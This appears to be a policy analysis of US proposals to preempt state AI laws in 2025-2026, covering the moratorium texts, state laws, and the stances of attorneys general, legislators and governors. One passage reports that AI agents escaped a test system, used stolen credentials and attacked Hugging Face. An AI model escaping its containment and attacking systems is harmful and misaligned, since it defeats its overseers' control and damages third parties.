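Cantwell's summary appears to be wrong about Colorado, which it lists as the first state to ban rent-setting algorithms. A bill failed there in 2024, and Governor Polis vetoed another in late May 2025. The summary also lists bans in San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis, which are relevant because the moratorium covered local laws. These bans target software that recommends rents, so they would probably have become unenforceable, but a general ban on price-fixing would have had a good chance of surviving.

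The warning about spam calls was weaker. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* lists automatic dialling laws in four states, the oldest a 1981 law in Arkansas. It argues that these laws were not generally applicable because they treat machines differently from human callers. It also treats the diallers as AI because they can call numbers without a person. But the bill's definition required predictions, recommendations or decisions, and a machine dialling through a list arguably makes none. Newer systems that choose whom to call fit the definition more plausibly.

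Cantwell and Haykel also disagreed about laws on a state's own use of AI. Cantwell thought the moratorium would stop states from enforcing rules on the commercial AI they buy, and cited laws in Maryland and New Hampshire. Haykel rated the New Hampshire law unlikely to be blocked because it did not appear to regulate AI in interstate commerce. Commercial software sold across state lines is part of interstate commerce, which supports Cantwell's view. But a state that tells its own agencies how to use a product is acting more like a customer than a regulator, and it would be odd for a bill meant to free the AI market to stop customers from setting terms.

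### Four laws under each version

The table shows how three versions of the moratorium would have affected four kinds of law. The results for the Senate text and the compromise assume that the funding condition bound the state. The last column gives Haykel's estimate, published on 6 June, of the chance that the House and Senate proposals would void the law.

| Law | House-passed text | Senate text of 5 June | Five-year compromise | Haykel's rating |
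|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's AI disclosure law | Blocked | Blocked | Probably blocked | Likely |
| Arkansas's ban on explicit AI images | Any criminal penalties survive | Probably blocked | Unclear | Not rated |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Probably survives | Probably survives | At greater risk | Possible |
| An ordinary fraud statute | Survives | Survives | Very probably survives | Not rated |

Utah's law requires businesses in some circumstances to tell consumers that they are dealing with generative AI, and makes them liable if they do not. It is the easiest case because it singles out AI and imposes a substantive requirement, so it does not qualify for the exception for general laws. Under the compromise, Utah could have argued that its law concerned deceptive practices, but the burden falls entirely on companies using AI. The state could still have used its older consumer laws against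 businesses whose chatbots deceived customers, but it could no longer have required disclosure when no one had been deceived.

Whether Arkansas could still have enforced its ban on sexual AI images depends on the ban's penalties, which the governors did not specify. If the ban is criminal, as many such bans are, the House text would have protected it. The 5 June text would not have, unless a court treated the ban as part of a wider law on sexual images. The compromise protected laws on child sexual abuse material and a person's likeness, but this ban might not have qualified because it puts most of its burden on AI. The most similar law Haykel discusses is a Virginia law against deepfakes used for fraud or defamation. Haykel thought the House text would spare that law's criminal part but might void victims' right to sue.

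Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects musicians and others from unauthorised copies of their voices. Cantwell's summary groups it with laws that "specifically call out AI", but Bullock says it bans copying a voice by any technological means and doesn't name AI. If Bullock is right, there is a good case for calling the law general, because it would treat older sound-editing software the same way as AI. But Tennessee plainly passed it because of AI. Haykel thought the outcome might depend on whether a court looked only at the 2024 changes or at the state's whole law on publicity rights, which those changes extended.

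Blackburn negotiated the compromise partly to protect the ELVIS Act, but it may have left the law worse off. Arnold and Bullock argued that the phrase "undue or disproportionate burden" applied to every kind of law on the list, and that the ELVIS Act probably failed this test because AI companies would bear almost all of its effect. R Street's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* rejected this reading and treated the named laws as clarifications of an existing exemption. R Street's view fits what the negotiators seem to have wanted, but Arnold and Bullock's is closer to the text, and a company would have had strong reason to argue it in court.

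The fraud statute would have survived under all three versions, though the compromise made it slightly less secure. The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of trade unions, warned in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee that states could no longer enforce even long-standing common law against AI abuses if doing so placed an undue burden on companies. In theory, the same test applied to statutes on deception. A judge would have been very unlikely to find that a duty not to defraud people is an undue burden, but a company might have had more success against a novel claim about how it designed a chatbot.

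Haykel was more cautious than much of the campaign against the moratorium. Of 16 state laws, Haykel thought the proposals would likely void six, might void eight and were unlikely to void two. The six are Utah's law, Colorado's law on AI discrimination, two Illinois laws on AI in hiring and two California laws on disclosure. Haykel chose the 16 laws as illustrations, so the proportions are a poor guide to state law as a whole. Haykel's employer wanted the moratorium to fail, which makes Haykel's doubts about its effect more credible.

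Those doubts extend to children's online safety, perhaps the opponents' most persuasive subject. Haykel examined laws in New York, Connecticut and Utah that restrict addictive feeds or the use of children's data, and concluded only that the moratorium might block all three. Haykel wrote that the drafters did not appear to be targeting these laws, although the plain wording could cover them. Cantwell's office was more confident, arguing that a law on harmful feeds necessarily regulates the automated systems behind them.

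The moratorium would more clearly have covered laws on AI companions. Cantwell's office cited a Minnesota proposal to keep minors off companion chatbots used for recreation and a New York proposal to require chatbot companies to provide suicide hotline details. Such laws would single out AI, as Utah's does, so the House text would have made them unenforceable for ten years unless they carried criminal penalties.

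## Whether state officials would accept a federal standard in place of state laws

State officials complained in all three 2025 letters that nothing would replace the laws the moratorium blocked. They may have been willing to accept a good enough replacement, or its absence may simply have been the easiest thing to criticise. Congress and the White House have since proposed several more plans to preempt state AI laws, some with federal rules attached, and state officials' responses to these plans reveal more about their position than the letters do. Most of those who responded want federal rules, but few have agreed to give up their own laws in return, and the attorneys general have hardened their joint position.

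### Weiser's offer and Obernolte's account

The attorneys general who wrote in May 2025 asked for a role in enforcing any federal AI law. Congress could give them that role whether it preempted state rules or kept them alongside federal ones.

Weiser, one of the four who led that letter, sent Congress a separate letter when other attorneys general wrote again in November 2025. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he wrote that the best framework "would, in most areas, preempt state authority" and let state attorneys general enforce uniform federal standards. The federal rules would have to be "robust and protective" and vary with the risks of AI in different sectors. He had taken the same view of data privacy since 2019, when he cited the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial regulation law, as a model for state enforcement. He opposed broad preemption without such a federal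 law, and thought bad state laws, including Colorado's own, should be improved.

New York Attorney General Letitia James, who led the joint letter in November 2025, told reporters that "every state should be able to enact and enforce its own AI regulations" (Insurance Journal, 2025). She made no exception for cases where Congress had passed good rules, but the proposal she was responding to contained none.

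Obernolte took a position close to Weiser's in February 2026. He told a policy conference that the moratorium had been "a messaging amendment" and that he was "flabbergasted" when the House passed it. Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026) quotes him saying that the federal government should "go first and define where the lanes are", meaning that Congress should decide which matters it will regulate and leave the rest to the states. He now wanted preemption and federal rules in the same bill.

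Obernolte's account of 2025 is hard to believe in full. Guthrie had put the clause in the committee's own text, so removing it required a majority vote, and Republicans had the majority. Obernolte had also argued in committee that the government's AI spending depended on the clause. But he has since conceded the states' main complaint, that Congress should not block their laws before writing its own.

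### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders were trying to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Trump supported them on social media and called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) noted that the leaders had not released the details. State officials therefore had no federal standard to judge.

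State officials treated the plan as equivalent to the old moratorium. Thirty-six attorneys general, led by those of New York, North Carolina, New Hampshire and Utah, urged Congress to "not inject an AI moratorium" into the defence bill, as JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* reported. They also offered to work with Congress on "a substantive effort" if it was serious about AI. State legislators sent their own letter, which had 280 signatures according to MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025), slightly more than in June. Congress passed the bill without the moratorium.

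The coalition of attorneys general had shrunk slightly, from 37 states to 32, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's list. Arkansas, Colorado, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia were no longer listed, and Idaho had joined. The absences are weak evidence that attorneys general had changed their minds, since Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, still opposed the moratorium.

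On 11 December Trump issued an executive order instead. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order relied on lawsuits and limits on federal funding. Trump directed the US attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states with AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Route Fifty reported that the order made exceptions for child safety, data centres and state governments' own purchases of AI. The White House also said it would not target laws meant to prevent fraud or protect consumers.

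These exceptions addressed some of the most persuasive complaints of 2025, and Obernolte hoped they would give people "some comfort". But five of the main associations of state and local officials objected within days, including the National Conference of State Legislatures, the U.S. Conference of Mayors and NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers. Their *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) warned of weaker protections and costly lawsuits. It asked Trump to work with states and cities on a "strong, unified framework", starting with a joint working group, but did not say whether state laws should give way to that framework.

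The order did little to deter the states. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans were among the sponsors. In Illinois they voted almost unanimously to make developers of the largest models hire independent auditors. By June, ABC News had found no sign that the White House had sued a state over its AI law or withheld money under the order, although in April the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law.

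In March 2026 the White House published a legislative plan that did include federal rules. It recommended that Congress act on parental controls, age checks, and safeguards against sexual exploitation and self-harm, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those protecting children, and their control over where companies build data centres. But the plan also called on Congress to stop states from enforcing AI safety and discrimination rules. Legislators in the states with the most ambitious AI laws criticised it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). New York and California had passed strict safety laws for AI developers the year before, so a lighter federal standard would have reduced their residents' protection.

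### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte released his own draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. It was much milder than the moratorium. It would have suspended only state laws on the development of AI models, and for three years instead of ten. States could still have regulated models after their release and passed generally applicable laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI twice a year.

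Twelve days later, 203 legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject the preemption. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they objected that the draft would override state laws on developing any AI model "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections".

This repeated the complaint of 2025, but it was now only partly true because the draft set federal requirements for the companies building the most powerful models. However, the draft preempted state laws on the development of any model. Audits of four companies would not obviously replace state laws on the other subjects the legislators listed, including models trained on copyrighted work or child abuse material, models that discriminate against workers or home buyers, and consumers' privacy. The legislators also expected technology companies to use the preemption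 clause in court against laws that Congress had not meant to block. That fear is reasonable because experts disagree over what counts as a generally applicable law.

In their joint letter, the legislators offered to "collaborate on thoughtful national policy", which suggests that some might have accepted a fuller set of federal rules. But they also argued that freezing states' power to address AI harms "fundamentally violates" the principle that states are laboratories of democracy. That argument applies to any preemption, however good the federal rules are. The signatories probably included some legislators who would have accepted a federal standard and others who would have opposed any preemption.

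The signatories had changed considerably since 2025. Lawmakers from every state signed the first letter, but none from eight states, including Texas and Florida, signed the new one. Twenty-eight of the new letter's signatories were from Vermont. Only 51 had also signed in June 2025, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. Guffey and Larson, whose names came first on the original letter, signed both letters, as did Fiefia, the former Google employee from Utah. Robert Rodriguez of Colorado also signed the new letter, although he had joined Polis and Weiser in 2024 in warning that a patchwork of state laws would hurt small firms.

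The letter therefore shows that many state legislators opposed even a short and fairly narrow preemption. It is weak evidence of what the roughly 200 people who signed in 2025 but not in 2026 think. Some may now accept a federal standard, but others may have left office or not been reached by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which organised both letters.

Opposition to the draft extended beyond state legislators. House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, according to Tech Times, and ABC News reported harsh criticism from leading members of both parties.

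### Federal rules on top of state ones

The debate changed after 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-source AI models, reported a cyberattack. Within days OpenAI admitted that its own AI agents had carried out the attack, after getting out of a test system and using stolen login details. In early August, 15 Republican attorneys general led by Brenna Bird of Iowa demanded that OpenAI keep its records and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests.

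By September, Senators Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill on the most advanced models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised what Reuters had learned of the terms. Developers would have a legal duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, but the reported federal rules were far stronger than those in any earlier preemption plan.

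Less than two weeks after the Reuters report, 26 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders calling federal oversight "urgently needed", according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) lists what they wanted in any federal law, including expert-led oversight of safety testing, government investigations of AI incidents, and international cooperation on the pace of AI development. They also insisted on a "prohibition on preemption of state laws" and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules.

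In 2026, many attorneys general described the strong federal law they wanted but still refused to give up state laws in exchange for it. This is the best evidence that they object to preemption itself, because in 2025 they could say that Congress was offering nothing in return. They wanted a federal minimum that states could add to, much like the federal laws on medical and financial privacy that six of them had praised in June 2025.

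They also had more state laws to lose by then. The letter cited laws in California, New York and Illinois, as Connecticut Daily Intel (2026) reported in *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*. New York's law, effective 1 January 2027, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

Colorado signed the letter, which is odd because Weiser had endorsed preemption in most areas only ten months before. He may have changed his mind after seeing what Congress and the White House proposed. Or he may have regarded the ban on preemption as an opening demand that he could drop later in exchange for a strong enough law. In that case, other signatories may be more flexible than they appear in the letter.

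The coalition was smaller than in 2025 and much more Democratic. Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma was the only Republican to sign. The attorneys general of New Hampshire, Tennessee and Utah, who had helped lead the 2025 letters, did not. The letter asked for much more than the survival of state laws, so Republicans who opposed preemption could still have declined to sign because they objected to heavy federal regulation or to an international effort to pace AI. The August letter to OpenAI shows that many Republican attorneys general still meant to police AI companies themselves.

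### The governors' division of work

The governors have come closer to a bargain. In October 2026 Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat who chairs the National Governors Association, announced a bipartisan governors' group on AI. He said that without federal leadership "the governors cannot just sit on our hands" (Sloan, 2026, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*).

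The group published its principles on 22 November. According to the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026), Moore leads the group with Josh Stein of North Carolina, also a Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah. Cox signed the Republican governors' letter in 2025 but Braun did not, according to the Republican Governors Association's list.

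Under the principles, the federal government would deal with national and international risks from AI development, while states would protect their residents and govern how people and organisations use AI. The governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models, a requirement that developers report serious incidents, and federal and state rules that do not duplicate or contradict each other, according to *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

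The line between developing AI and using it is roughly the one Fu and Phillips-Robins recommended in 2025 and Obernolte's June draft adopted. If governors think Washington should handle the national risks of developing AI, they have less reason to defend state safety laws for developers, such as New York's. But the four did not offer to give up those laws. In a joint television interview, they urged Congress to be careful about overriding state AI laws and to write national standards with the states. The attorneys general of Maryland and North Carolina had signed the September letter, so Moore and Stein would have contradicted them by offering to give up state laws.

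Under such a bargain, most state officials would probably keep control over chatbots, hiring software and deepfakes, the subjects of most of the laws named in the 2025 letters. The dispute would be over the few states that regulate how companies build and test the largest models, which is the hardest case and one the principles leave open.

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the preemption proposals. The governors addressed their principles to the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected that Democratic control might bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws. Nearly all the attorneys general who rejected preemption in September are Democrats, so a Democratic majority that wanted to override state laws would have to overcome opposition from officials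 in its own party.
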